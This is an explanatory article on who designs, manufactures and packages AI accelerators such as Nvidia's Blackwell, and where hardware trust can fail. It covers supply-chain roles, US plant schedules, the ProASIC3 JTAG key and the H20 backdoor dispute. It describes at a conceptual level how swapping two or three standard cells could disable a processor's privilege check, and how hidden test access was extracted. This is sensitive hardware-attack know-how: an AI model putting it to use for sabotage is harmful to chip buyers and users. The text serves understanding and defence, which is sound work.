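# Who designs, makes and assembles advanced AI chips, and where trust in them can fail

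## How a chip goes from specification to server

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Data-centre operators buy thousands of these chips to train and run AI models. Almost no company makes one alone. One firm designs the circuits, using software and ready-made parts from others, and another manufactures the silicon. Further firms supply the memory, join the pieces into one component and build that component into a server. The work usually crosses several borders. Each firm passes its result on as a file or a physical part, and the next firm can examine only some of what it receives.

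Designing and making an advanced chip takes 12 to 24 months and hundreds of engineers, according to *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*. This report from the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) and the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), two American research bodies, presents the conclusions of a January 2013 workshop of chip and software specialists. A buyer wants to know whether the finished chip matches its design intent, which covers both what the designers meant it to do and what they meant it not to do.

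### Design house, foundry and fab

A design house is a company that designs chips. Most are now fabless, meaning they own no factory, and Nvidia is the best-known example in AI. A foundry is a company that makes chips designed by other companies. The largest foundry, the Taiwanese firm TSMC, has worked this way since 1987 and sells no chips under its own name, so it does not compete with its customers. According to its annual report, TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025.

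A fab, or fabrication plant, is a factory where chips are made. TSMC and its subsidiaries run nine in Taiwan and others in China, Japan and the United States. Knowing that TSMC made a chip is therefore not enough to identify the fab, or even the country, it came from.

Chip design and manufacturing are split because of cost. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a modern fab takes capital, equipment and process knowledge that a single design firm could not match. The design house therefore has to get its files to the foundry intact and rely on the foundry to make what they describe.

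### The rule as text and as code

Following one small function is enough to show the whole path from specification to server. Nearly every modern processor lets software perform certain operations only in a privileged mode. Without this restriction, any program could rewrite the operating system's settings or read another customer's data on a shared machine.

The source code of commercial accelerators is secret, so the example here is Ibex, a small open-source processor core. Ibex follows RISC-V, an openly published instruction set. An instruction set defines the commands a processor can carry out and the rules for doing so.

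Architects at the design house begin with a written specification. The RISC-V specification, for example, defines three privilege levels, each with a two-bit code: user (00), supervisor (01) and machine (11). If software attempts something its current level does not permit, the processor must raise an exception, interrupting the program and normally handing control to more trusted code. The specification's chapter *Control and Status Registers (CSRs)* gives every control register a 12-bit address, in which bits 9 and 8 encode the lowest level that may use the register. The machine status register is at address 300 in hexadecimal, or 0011 0000 0000 in binary. Bits 9 and 8 are both 1, so only machine-level code may access it. The cycle counter, at C00, has zeros in those bits, and a user program may read it.

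Few parts of a specification are as precise as the privilege rule. A full specification can run to thousands of pages of ordinary prose, with all its gaps and ambiguities. CCC and SRC also observed that architects describe what a chip should do but mostly leave out what it should not do, sometimes on purpose, to give the engineers downstream more freedom. A written prohibition like the privilege rule is therefore unusual.

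Design engineers then turn the specification into code in a hardware description language. They write at the register-transfer level (RTL), where each line describes how values move between storage elements on each tick of the clock. Ibex's *Control and Status Registers* lists only machine and user mode as supported, and the levels appear in the source file lowRISC's *ibex_pkg* as the same two-bit constants, 11 and 00. (lowRISC is the organisation behind the core.) The rule itself shrinks to a comparison:

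illegal = (address bits 9 and 8) > (current mode)

For a user program that tries to write the machine status register, 11 is greater than 00, so the result is 1 and the access is illegal. In Ibex, a single wire carries this result from the block that holds the control registers to the block that decodes instructions, where it leads to the exception.

Instead of writing this code itself, a design house can license a ready-made circuit design, called an IP block, from an IP vendor. A typical example is a processor core. The vendor supplies RTL code or a finished layout, often with firmware (low-level software) included. CCC and SRC judged that reputable vendors check their blocks well and make documentation available, but when a block comes from a less documented source, the buyer can hardly tell how much it was checked.

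### What the foundry supplies before any silicon exists

To go further, the engineers need to know what the factory can make. The foundry provides this information in a process design kit (PDK), a package of rules, models and data for one manufacturing process. According to *Understanding the PDK Generation Process* (Shaji, 2026), foundries release a PDK for each generation of technology, with design rules, measurements of how the wiring slows signals, and performance data for the standard circuits. *Introduction to the PDKs*, from the chip design training programme UNIC-CASS, also lists simulation models of individual transistors, layer definitions and the files that set up the design software to check a drawing.

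A process design kit usually comes with a standard cell library, a catalogue of small pre-drawn circuits such as logic gates, inverters and storage elements. Engineers assemble a chip's logic from these cells and rarely draw transistors one by one. For each cell, the library gives its logical function, its speed and power use under various conditions, its outline with the positions of its connections, and the full drawing of its shapes. Libraries typically hold hundreds of cell types. The American foundry SkyWater has openly published the kit for an older process, and SkyWater's *S8 Process Design Kit* covers seven libraries for that process.

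Design houses can also buy a library from a specialist or draw their own. They still need the foundry, because a gate's speed depends on the process used to make its transistors, and only the foundry knows that process and has measured the results. By 2025 TSMC had provided around 4,000 PDKs and more than 58,000 technology files, which adapt design software to a given process. Its catalogue of libraries and IP blocks, including those from partners, contained about 93,000 titles.

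A designer relies on the foundry long before any chip is made. According to *PDK Basics*, OCDCpro's guide for open-source chip designers, no layout, simulation or verification can reflect a real chip without the foundry's process design kit. If the foundry's transistor models are wrong, a design can pass every simulation and still fail as a physical chip. The kit also matters for security, because someone at the foundry who wants to tamper with a design already has every cell in the library, drawn to the fab's own standards. Dorschel and colleagues study such an attacker, who only swaps one cell for another from the same library, so the altered file looks normal to the people who make the masks and the fab does not need to change its process.

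### Netlist and layout

Engineers pass the RTL code and the cell library to a synthesis program, one of a family of tools known as electronic design automation (EDA) software, which a handful of specialist vendors sell. The program's output is a netlist, a list of cells and the connections between them. With only two modes to tell apart, the privilege rule needs very little logic. Let *m* be 1 in machine mode and 0 in user mode, and let *a* and *b* be the two address bits. Then

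illegal = (*a* OR *b*) AND (NOT *m*)

which takes one OR gate, one inverter and one AND gate. A real synthesis run would merge these with neighbouring logic, but the scale is right. In a chip with billions of transistors, the boundary between trusted and untrusted software can hang on a few cells.

Suppose someone replaces the inverter with a buffer, a cell that passes its input through unchanged. The formula becomes (*a* OR *b*) AND *m*. User programs can now reach the machine-level registers, but machine-level code cannot, so the chip would fail the first time anyone switched it on. A tamperer would need a change that lets both through. In Ibex designs laid out for two older manufacturing processes, Dorschel and colleagues found that exchanging two or three cells did this by making the privilege check succeed in every mode.

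In the next step, physical design, engineers use more EDA software to place every cell on the chip, route the wires between them and produce a layout file, usually in the GDSII format. The file contains only the geometric shapes for each layer of the chip, so the privilege rule is now a set of unlabelled rectangles among billions. A design house without the staff for this work can hire a design-service firm, which receives RTL code or a netlist and returns a layout. TSMC lists 29 such design-centre partners, along with 13 EDA partners and 37 IP partners.

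Tape-out means sending the finished layout file to the foundry. It is the sharpest boundary in the process because the design house can rerun any check on its own computers until then, but afterward mostly waits for chips.

### From mask to server

A mask is a patterned plate through which a machine projects light to print one layer of the chip, and an advanced chip needs dozens. A mask shop turns each layer of the layout file into a mask. The shop may be a separate company or a department of the foundry; TSMC makes its own masks. Mask makers distort the shapes in advance to compensate for the way light blurs at this scale, so the masks don't match the layout exactly. Foundries may also adjust a layout to make it manufacturable, generally in consultation with the designers, but CCC and SRC noted that a change can be made without the designers' knowledge.

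In the fab, machines print, etch and deposit the layers one after another on a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many copies of the chip. The transistors are at the bottom, with a dozen or more layers of metal wiring above them. When the wafer is complete, test engineers press fine probes onto each copy, apply electrical patterns and record the responses. The wafer is then cut into individual pieces called dies, and the dies that passed the tests go on to packaging.

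For a simple chip, packaging means mounting one die in a protective case with electrical contacts, and some firms do only packaging and testing. An AI accelerator needs advanced packaging, which joins several dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory into one component. TSMC offers this packaging under the name CoWoS. The memory comes from a different manufacturer, which designs it and makes it in its own fabs. The packager receives the dies and memory stacks and returns a component that needs testing again, because a joint can fail even if every part works.

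Someone then loads data into the chip, including secrets such as cryptographic keys. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, treats this as a separate stage, called provisioning. Whoever handles the keys may be able to read or impersonate the chip later, even if everyone else did their work well.

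The server assembler, or a board maker working for it, solders the packaged chips to circuit boards along with power regulators, connectors and dozens of supporting chips. The assembler then puts the boards in a chassis with cooling and networking and installs firmware from the design house and other suppliers before the server goes to the buyer.

The privilege rule can still fail at this late stage, even if every gate is perfect. A RISC-V processor starts in machine mode, and firmware must set up the protections and then switch to user mode before it runs anything untrusted. If the firmware doesn't do this, the gates have no restrictions to enforce. The RISC-V specification describes machine-mode code as usually "inherently trusted". It also allows for a debug mode, meant for fault-finding and factory tests, with even more access than machine mode. A chip can therefore contain a way around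 its own privilege rule by design.

### What the ordinary checks leave out

Engineers check the work at nearly every step. In each of the main checks, they compare what was just made with a reference.

| Check | What engineers examine | Yardstick | Who supplies the yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Behaviour of the RTL code on chosen inputs | Behaviour expected from the specification | Design house |
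| Equivalence checking | Netlist | RTL code | Design house, with an EDA vendor's tool |
| Design-rule check (DRC) | Widths and spacings of shapes in the layout | Limits of the manufacturing process | Foundry, in the PDK |
| Layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) | Circuit that software reads back from the layout | Netlist | Design house, with the foundry's rules for reading shapes |
| Wafer and package test | Electrical responses of the real chip | Responses predicted from the design | Usually the design house |

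To test the privilege rule, a simulation engineer writes a small user-mode program that tries to change the machine status register, and confirms that an exception follows. Equivalence checking is stronger, since it can prove mathematically that the netlist and the code agree on every input. The design-rule check does not test the privilege rule, so a malicious gate passes as long as its edges are far enough apart. The layout-versus-schematic check would catch a gate missing from the layout, but not one added to the code at the start, because the netlist and the layout would both contain it.

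Electrical testing is the only check in the table that examines the physical chip. It is also the least thorough, because a tester has seconds or minutes per chip and applies patterns chosen to reveal manufacturing defects. Across all the checks, according to CCC and SRC, the industry works to establish whether a chip does what its designers intended and puts very little effort into asking "Does it do anything else?" Their account is more than a decade old, and verification tools have improved since. On testing, though, Dorschel and colleagues reached much the same judgement in 2026, concluding that it is cheap and worth doing but can miss a well-made malicious circuit.

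A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a circuit that makes it do something its designers did not intend. It often has two parts: a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the effect it then has. For the privilege rule, the payload could be one extra gate that forces the "illegal" wire to 0, and the trigger could be the presence of two particular 32-bit numbers in two registers at the same moment. The chip behaves correctly until that pair appears. Such a Trojan is hard to find partly because there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, which would take a tester about 585 years to try at a billion per second.

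The altered Ibex designs have no trigger, and Dorschel and colleagues concede that an ordinary program would expose the change as soon as it tried something forbidden and succeeded. A trigger could help the change escape testing, but adding one would require exchanging many more cells, which would make the change easier to find by inspection.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a chip's RTL code does not allow a particular behavior. They state a property, such as "no sequence of user-mode instructions reaches machine mode except through an exception", and check it mathematically against the code. The proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down. It also applies only to the code, so it would not reveal a later change to the layout file.

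To examine the silicon itself, an inspector needs a golden reference to compare it with, meaning a design or chip known to be correct. The main difficulty is knowing that the reference is correct. If the reference is the design house's layout file, a match shows that the factory made what it received, but a Trojan already in the file will match too. Dorschel and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the design was clean when it left the design house. If the reference is another chip, it may well have been made on the same line with the same masks, so it could contain the same Trojan.

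Hardware assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a chip does what its designers intended and nothing harmful beyond that. It comes in degrees and depends on which kind of failure someone is worried about.

### Four kinds of failure

The first kind is alteration, where somebody deliberately changes the design or the chip, usually to insert a Trojan. Opinions differ on the stage at which this is most likely. CCC and SRC thought insertion during fabrication was harder and rarer than insertion during design, and expected testing to catch more of it. Rekhi and colleagues also consider a malicious designer the greater danger, because a designer knows which inputs are rare enough for a trigger, while a manufacturer must add hardware that an inspector might notice. The Ibex result weakens the last part of that argument, since exchanging cells adds no hardware. However, Dorschel and colleagues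 tested the altered chips only in simulation and did not manufacture them.

A chip can also depart from its designers' intent by accident, through an ambiguous sentence in the specification, a mistake in the code, a foundry's well-meant adjustment or a flaw in the manufacturing process. CCC and SRC judged vulnerabilities from such bugs more likely than Trojans. Bugs and Trojans can look identical from the outside, and nothing in the chip shows whether a flaw was deliberate. A privilege check that fails because an engineer mistyped a constant is as useful to an intruder as one that somebody sabotaged.

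A chip's design can be stolen even if the genuine chip is flawless. A thief might copy the layout file, or buy a chip and reverse-engineer it to make clones. A foundry could make more wafers than the customer ordered and sell the surplus chips, which would be practically indistinguishable from the real ones. One defence is to build additional "key" inputs into the logic, so that a chip works properly only after the owner has loaded the right secret at provisioning. Rekhi and colleagues list several published ways to defeat this defence, including comparing the locked netlist with designs the thief has seen before. Inspecting a chip for unwanted circuits doesn't reveal theft, so the evidence has to come from file-access logs, production counts and marks that are hard to forge.

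In the last kind of failure, a company orders chips from a foundry for a buyer it does not name, perhaps because export rules forbid the foundry to serve that buyer. The foundry receives a layout file that meets all its design rules and makes exactly what the file describes, and every die can pass every test. But the layout file doesn't show who will use the chip. Intermediaries make the true buyer harder to see, and they are a normal part of the business. Besides its design-centre partners, TSMC works with eight firms it calls value chain aggregators, which bring it other companies' designs. To find out who will use a chip, a foundry has to look at contracts, ownership and shipments, or recognise from the design what the chip is for.

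## Nvidia's Blackwell: one accelerator made across many firms and countries

Blackwell is the generation of AI accelerators that Nvidia launched in 2024. Its data-centre models are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia first sold for video games and that also suit machine learning. In its annual report, Nvidia (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung as its wafer suppliers, and SK hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers. It lists Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly, testing and packaging of the final products. Nvidia calls this supply chain "mainly concentrated in Asia", though it is expanding in the United States and Latin America.

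### From design files to racks

Nvidia is based in California, but its engineers work in many places. The company had about 42,000 employees in 38 countries at the end of its 2026 fiscal year, including 31,000 in research and development. Presumably only a small share of them could open Blackwell's design files. Nvidia also licenses technology from other companies, but its annual report does not name them.

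A Blackwell data-centre GPU has two compute dies, each about as large as a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. TSMC makes them on 4NP, a version of its 4-nanometre-class process built for Nvidia. Production started in Taiwan, and Nvidia changed one of the masks in 2024 because too few dies worked. TSMC's first fab near Phoenix, Arizona, has been in volume production since late 2024, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The fab made its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025, and by the summer of 2026 Nvidia reported that Phoenix was making them in volume. Two GPUs of the same model can therefore contain dies made on different continents.

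Eight stacks of HBM3e, a generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit around the compute dies. Each stack has several memory dies on top of a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. While a GPU runs an AI model, most of the model's numbers are stored in these stacks and reach the processor through base dies that Nvidia did not design. SK hynix had 58% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Samsung and Micron had 21% each, according to Counterpoint Research figures in CNA's *SK Hynix holds groundbreaking ceremony for $4 billion Indiana AI chip packaging*. SK hynix and Samsung make their stacks in South Korea, and Micron makes its stacks in Taiwan and Japan.

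TSMC joins the dies and the memory with CoWoS-L, a form of "chip on wafer on substrate" (CoWoS) packaging. The dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. In CoWoS-L, small pieces of silicon inside the interposer carry the densest connections. The interposer sits on a substrate, a larger board with coarser wiring that connects the package to the circuit board. Most of these substrates come from Japan and Taiwan.

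Advanced packaging is the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain. Handel Jones, an analyst at International Business Strategies, told The Indian Express that TSMC does about 95% of all advanced packaging and that its CoWoS output falls about 30% short of demand. All of the CoWoS lines are in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* describes how a wafer made in Phoenix therefore travels about 7,000 miles before it is cut into dies. The finished GPU then goes to a system assembler. In December 2026, Mint's *‘No more wafers’* confirmed that Arizona-made chips were still being sent to Taiwan.

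The last stage has partly moved to the United States. Wistron has opened a plant in Fort Worth, Texas, that makes the GB300 superchip, a board carrying Blackwell GPUs and a general-purpose processor. In August 2026 Foxconn was still building a factory in Houston for the trays that hold such boards. A full rack contains 72 GPUs, which together have 144 compute dies and 576 memory stacks. Nvidia plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years, but Tom's Hardware points out that this figure includes the full value of the finished systems, even the parts that are imported.

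### The American plants and their dates

In 2026 no factory in the United States made or packaged HBM, and none offered CoWoS. Three companies plan to change this, but two are behind their earlier schedules.

Amkor, an American packaging and testing company, is building a campus in Peoria, Arizona. In mid-2026 it expected to finish the first factory by the middle of 2027 and start production in early 2028. After Amkor's third-quarter results, Boursorama's *Un bilan contrasté par Amkor dont la dynamique reste positive* put completion at the end of 2027 and equipment installation in 2028, which makes an early-2028 start look unlikely. In September Amkor announced a second phase, which it expects to complete by the end of 2029, and raised the planned investment to about $12 billion.

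Agreements with TSMC and Nvidia should bring work to the site. In June 2026, TSMC and Amkor signed a 10-year deal under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing services from Amkor. Nvidia has also committed money in advance. Amkor says its agreements with Nvidia for capacity in Arizona and South Korea total $3 billion, of which $1.3 billion is for South Korea.

TSMC expects to offer its own CoWoS packaging in Arizona in 2028 or 2029. Its plans for the state include ten fabs and two packaging plants, as part of a $265 billion investment. The second fab should begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026).

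SK hynix broke ground on an HBM packaging plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, in August 2026. It now expects volume production in the second half of 2029, about a year later than it first planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix breaks ground on the first HBM plant in the US*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to start HBM4E production in Indiana in 2029* reports that the first product will be HBM4E, two generations after the memory in Blackwell. SK hynix intends to sell this HBM as American-made, although the plant will stack and test dies but not make them. The memory wafers will come from South Korea, and the base dies from South Korea, Taiwan or the United States.

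An accelerator packaged in Arizona in 2028 would therefore still carry imported memory, and one packaged in 2030 could carry memory stacks assembled in the United States from Korean silicon. Blackwell will probably be out of production by then.

US policy has been less consistent on packaging than on fabs. The Biden administration planned a $1.1 billion packaging research centre in Arizona, and the Trump administration effectively ended the project in 2025. An administration official told The Indian Express that packaging remained a priority and that nine packaging projects had received federal money.

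### Vera Rubin

Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, pairs a processor called Vera with a GPU called Rubin. The Rubin package again has two large compute dies and eight memory stacks, with 12 memory dies in each stack. Including each stack's base die, the memory stacks contain 104 dies, alongside the two compute dies Nvidia designed. The platform is due to use SK hynix's HBM4, according to The Tribune's *SK hynix launches USD 3.87 billion US HBM packaging project in Indiana*.

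The supply chain still runs through Taiwan. Nvidia says more than a million rack components for Vera Rubin come together there from 25 factory sites. It lists TSMC, SPIL, Kinsus, KYEC and UMTC (Unimicron) as its wafer and chip partners. SPIL usually packages chips, KYEC tests them, and Kinsus and Unimicron make substrates, so they probably do the same for Rubin, though Nvidia does not specify their roles. Foxconn, Pegatron, Quanta, Wistron and Inventec build the systems. Wistron is also preparing to make Vera Rubin boards in Fort Worth.

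The Phoenix fab that makes Blackwell wafers cannot readily switch to Rubin, because Rubin's compute dies need TSMC's newer 3-nanometre-class process. TSMC plans to run that process in its second Arizona fab. Rubin will therefore depend more on Taiwan for at least its first year than late Blackwell production did.

### Who could change what

Nvidia's contracts with its suppliers are secret, so outsiders can't say exactly which files each firm receives. The table below is an inference from what each firm needs to do its job.

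| Firm | Design information it holds | What it could change | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Specification, RTL code, netlist, layout and firmware | Any circuit of its own, before tape-out | Colleagues who review the work; outsiders have little to compare it with |
| EDA and IP vendors | Their own tools and circuit blocks, usually not the whole chip | The design, through a doctored tool or block | Nvidia, through simulation and checks with another vendor's tools |
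| TSMC as mask maker and foundry | Complete layout of the compute dies, but not the RTL code | Any layer of those dies | Nvidia, by testing chips or taking samples apart |
| SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | Complete design of their memory, and the rules for connecting it to the GPU | Memory dies, and base dies they make themselves | Nvidia and the packager, but only through the memory's behaviour |
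| Substrate makers | Wiring plan of the substrate | Wires and layers in the substrate | The packager, through electrical tests and X-rays |
| TSMC as packager | Interposer layout, and the position and connections of every die | The interposer; which dies and stacks go into a package | Nvidia, through final tests, X-rays and die serial numbers |
| Independent test firms | Test patterns and expected responses | Test records, and any settings or keys they load | Nvidia, by retesting samples and comparing records |
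| Foxconn, Wistron and other assemblers | Board drawings, parts lists and firmware files | Components on the board, and firmware | Nvidia or the buyer, through board inspection and firmware signatures |

Nvidia appears in the last column of almost every row because it alone holds a full description of what the compute dies should do. A data-centre operator that buys the server has none of the design files. It can inspect the board and check the firmware's signature, but it mostly has to trust that Nvidia has checked the silicon and that Nvidia itself is honest.

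TSMC has two rows in the table because it both makes the dies and packages them. As long as it does both, the packager is not an independent check on the foundry. Amkor could provide some separation, but much depends on the contract. If Amkor works as TSMC's subcontractor, it will probably report problems to TSMC. If it works directly for Nvidia, it can compare incoming dies with Nvidia's own records.

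The memory row is the hardest to fill with good answers. Nvidia can write data into a stack, read it back and measure the speed, but it has no layout of the memory dies to compare them with. Error-correcting codes, which are extra bits stored with the data so that the GPU can detect accidental errors, do not solve this. They normally involve no secret, so a malicious base die could in principle alter the data and calculate new check bits to match. There is no public evidence that any HBM supplier has done this, and suppliers have strong commercial reasons not to, since Nvidia is among their most valuable customers.

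### When several companies are the designer

In the table, one company knows the whole design of the compute dies, but that is not true of every accelerator. Google developed its TPU (tensor processing unit), a custom chip, for its own data centres. It defines the architecture, but for most generations it has worked with Broadcom, an American chip company. The two firms publish few details, but by most accounts Broadcom does much of the physical design, contributes its own circuits for high-speed connections and deals with TSMC. Press reports name MediaTek, a Taiwanese design company, as a partner on some newer versions.

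When Google and Broadcom split the design of a TPU, "the design matches the designer's intent" can mean that it matches Google's statement of what the chip should compute or Broadcom's more detailed record of how the chip does it. If Broadcom returns a netlist, Google can run an equivalence check against its own RTL code. If Broadcom supplies a block as a finished layout, Google has no code to check it against and must test the block's behaviour or trust Broadcom's assurances. The foundry that makes the chip will faithfully reproduce both firms' contributions, including any change that one made without telling the other.

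Packaging suppliers can vary too. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. Intel already does advanced packaging at scale in New Mexico, so TPUs could eventually follow a quite different route from Nvidia GPUs, through another set of companies.

### What moving the fab changes

President Trump has argued that making more chips in the United States is critical to national security. This can refer to security of supply, which means getting enough chips even during a war or trade dispute, or to integrity, which means that a chip matches what its designers intended. Either can fail without the other, since a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could stop deliveries without changing the chips, and sabotaged chips can still arrive on time.

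The Phoenix fab contributes less to supply than its size suggests, at least until local packaging opens. During a blockade, TSMC might keep making Blackwell wafers in Arizona, but it would have nowhere nearby to turn them into GPUs. Moving packaging to Intel's lines would take time, because Nvidia designed the package for CoWoS-L and a new interposer can take months to design. The new packaging plants matter so much because they would make the fab useful in such a crisis.

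Making chips in Arizona helps protect their integrity mainly because American law applies there. American investigators can demand records from the fab and question its staff, and American courts can punish an employee who tampers with a mask. Nvidia warns its investors that some countries where its products are made may protect its designs less well than the United States does. The government can also vet people more easily at a domestic plant. But someone has to require that vetting, and a factory is not automatically accredited for defence work because it is in the United States.

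These powers may deter an insider, and they help after someone has found a problem, but they don't make an altered gate easier to detect. The Arizona fab belongs to the same company as the Taiwanese ones and uses the same design files, and its employees can also be bribed. If someone at Nvidia or an IP vendor had weakened a privilege check before tape-out, the fab would reproduce the weakness. The memory would still come from Asia, and for now a packager in Taiwan would still handle every bare die outside American jurisdiction.

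A second fab making the same die, in Arizona or anywhere else, would let inspectors compare samples from the two sites. A change made at only one site should show up as a difference. Inspectors would need to take the Arizona samples before the wafers left for Taiwan. The comparison would miss a change in the layout file or mask data that both sites used.

Nvidia has added suppliers to build what it calls "redundancy and resilience", which makes sense when one packager cannot meet demand. But this also gives more companies access to its chips, because each new packager needs the interposer drawings and handles the bare dies. When Amkor's Arizona lines open, Nvidia will be less exposed to a blockade of Taiwan, but one more company will be able to swap a die.

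## Access left in by the designer: the ProASIC3 key and the Nvidia H20 dispute

An independent packager can compare incoming dies with Nvidia's records, but this cannot reveal hidden access that Nvidia itself put into the design. In 2012 two researchers reported such access in a chip sold for military use, and the maker disputed their account. In 2025 the Chinese government accused Nvidia of something similar without publishing any technical finding.

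### The ProASIC3 key

The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the customer sets after buying it by loading a configuration file. The American company Actel designed it in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to eeNews Europe. Microsemi, also American, later bought Actel. The configuration file is the customer's own design, so customers care a great deal whether anyone can read it back out of the chip.

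*Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) reported an undocumented way to do that and more. The researchers worked through the chip's JTAG port, a standard set of pins for testing chips and circuit boards. They looked for commands that the maker's own programming files don't use, and found functions that could be unlocked only with a secret key. They recovered the key by measuring faint electrical signals from the chip while it checked their guesses, since these signals vary slightly with the data a circuit is handling. Extracting the key took one day, and the same key worked in four families of chips, according to the researchers' summary in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012).

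Someone with the key could copy the configuration, replace it, change the customer's own keys or permanently damage the chip, but they would need to reach the JTAG pins or control another device wired to them. The access is built into the silicon, so no software update can remove it, and the owner can get rid of it only by replacing the chip.

Skorobogatov recounts in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that an early draft of the paper became public by accident on 28 May 2012, and that rumours spread of Chinese manufacturers putting backdoors into American chips. The researchers had probably encouraged the rumours by describing the chip as made in China, but they attributed the access to Actel, the chip's manufacturer, and had no evidence that a factory had added it. A keyed set of test commands shared by four product families looks much more like the work of Actel's designers.

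Microsemi replied on 31 May that the researchers were describing an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. It said that every device leaves the factory with this facility disabled, and that once a customer has programmed the chip, only the customer's passcode can open it. SecurityWeek asked how a key could be in the chip if the facility was disabled, and whether the researchers had tested a new device or a used one.

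The researchers answered that Microsemi did not tell customers about a fuse, a setting that a customer can make only once. Computerwoche reports that unless this fuse was set, the passcode did not protect the test facility. The researchers also said they could recover the passcode within hours. Microsemi said it could not confirm the attack because it did not have their equipment, and the researchers replied that a published patent described the method.

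The result called for caution at the time because nobody else had confirmed it and Skorobogatov was trying to sell the scanning technique, as Slashdot's *Backdoor Found In China-Made US Military Chip* pointed out. But Microsemi never denied that the test facility existed. The two sides disagreed about how well a customer could lock it and whether customers had enough information to try.

### Debug port, flaw or backdoor

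People used all three terms for the same circuit. The terms are easier to tell apart if each is defined by what the maker documents, what the access is for and who holds the key.

| | Documentation | Purpose | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug port | Customers know that it exists and how to close it | Testing and fault-finding | The maker during production, then the customer |
| Flaw | None, because nobody planned the access | None | Nobody at first, then whoever discovers the weakness |
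| Backdoor | Someone keeps it from the chip's owner | Access despite the owner's protections | Someone other than the owner |

The ProASIC3 fits partly into several rows. If Microsemi's account is right, the access was meant to serve as a debug port, and nearly every complex chip needs something like that. The missing documentation and the maker's key fit a backdoor. Two outsiders were able to extract the key easily because of a flaw that Actel presumably never intended.

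Skorobogatov and Woods used a dictionary definition of a backdoor as any undocumented way into a computer system or its data. A researcher can check whether a chip meets this definition without knowing anyone's motives, but the definition covers both forgotten test commands and espionage. A court, or a government deciding whether to buy from Microsemi again, would want to tell the two apart, which would require design records, internal emails or testimony from the engineers.

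Documentation would have helped only partly in this case. Customers who knew about the fuse could have set it, and the most cautious could have kept the chip out of their most sensitive equipment. But they could not have replaced the key, which was identical in every chip.

### The H20 summons

The H20 is a data-centre GPU that Nvidia built for China, with its performance reduced to stay within American export limits. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to let sales resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip and hand over supporting material. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

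The regulator offered very little evidence. In the wording TRT World published, it cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. It did not identify a circuit, a piece of firmware or a repeatable test.

The claim may come from a 2025 Reuters interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer. Foster said that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. He also proposed that regulators adopt new rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which suggests that the chips did not already have such a shutdown mechanism.

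Nvidia's spokesperson denied that the chips contained backdoors or gave anyone a means of remote access or control. In August, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* went further and also argued that no government should require such features. Finding a remote shutdown command in the chips would prove the denial false. But the denial concerns *remote* control, so it might not have covered a facility like the ProASIC3's, which an attacker opens through pins on the chip. The H20 almost certainly has some factory test functions, and these could exist without Nvidia having lied.

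Neither side appears to have published the material that the CAC requested. Outsiders have no technical evidence for the accusation, and they cannot check Nvidia's denial without its design files and firmware source code. The burden of proof in this case should fall on the accuser.

Over the next two months, the press reported that Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the H20, and had then told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. The Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China, but Nvidia had sold none by late February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). An order came only after what Tom's Hardware called months of uncertainty from Beijing. In August 2026 Nvidia put its revenue from Chinese data centres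 near zero, and it has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

The backdoor allegation may have caused some of the lost sales, or it may have given Chinese officials a convenient reason for a policy they already favoured. China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. American rules on the H200 also changed repeatedly and, according to Lawfare, included checks on customers and a cap on volume. China still bought some Nvidia chips. The company sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026.

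### Working out where a chip is

Part of the CAC's allegation was that Nvidia can locate its chips. One way to do this relies on the speed of light and a modern GPU's ability to sign a message with its own key. It needs no satellite receiver or hidden transmitter.

An operator sets up a "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the total delay. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip replied. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and has to cover the distance twice, so

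maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 ms therefore means the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables do not run straight, network equipment adds delay and signing takes the chip time. If part of the path could be a radio link, which carries signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, the safer limit is 1,500 km.

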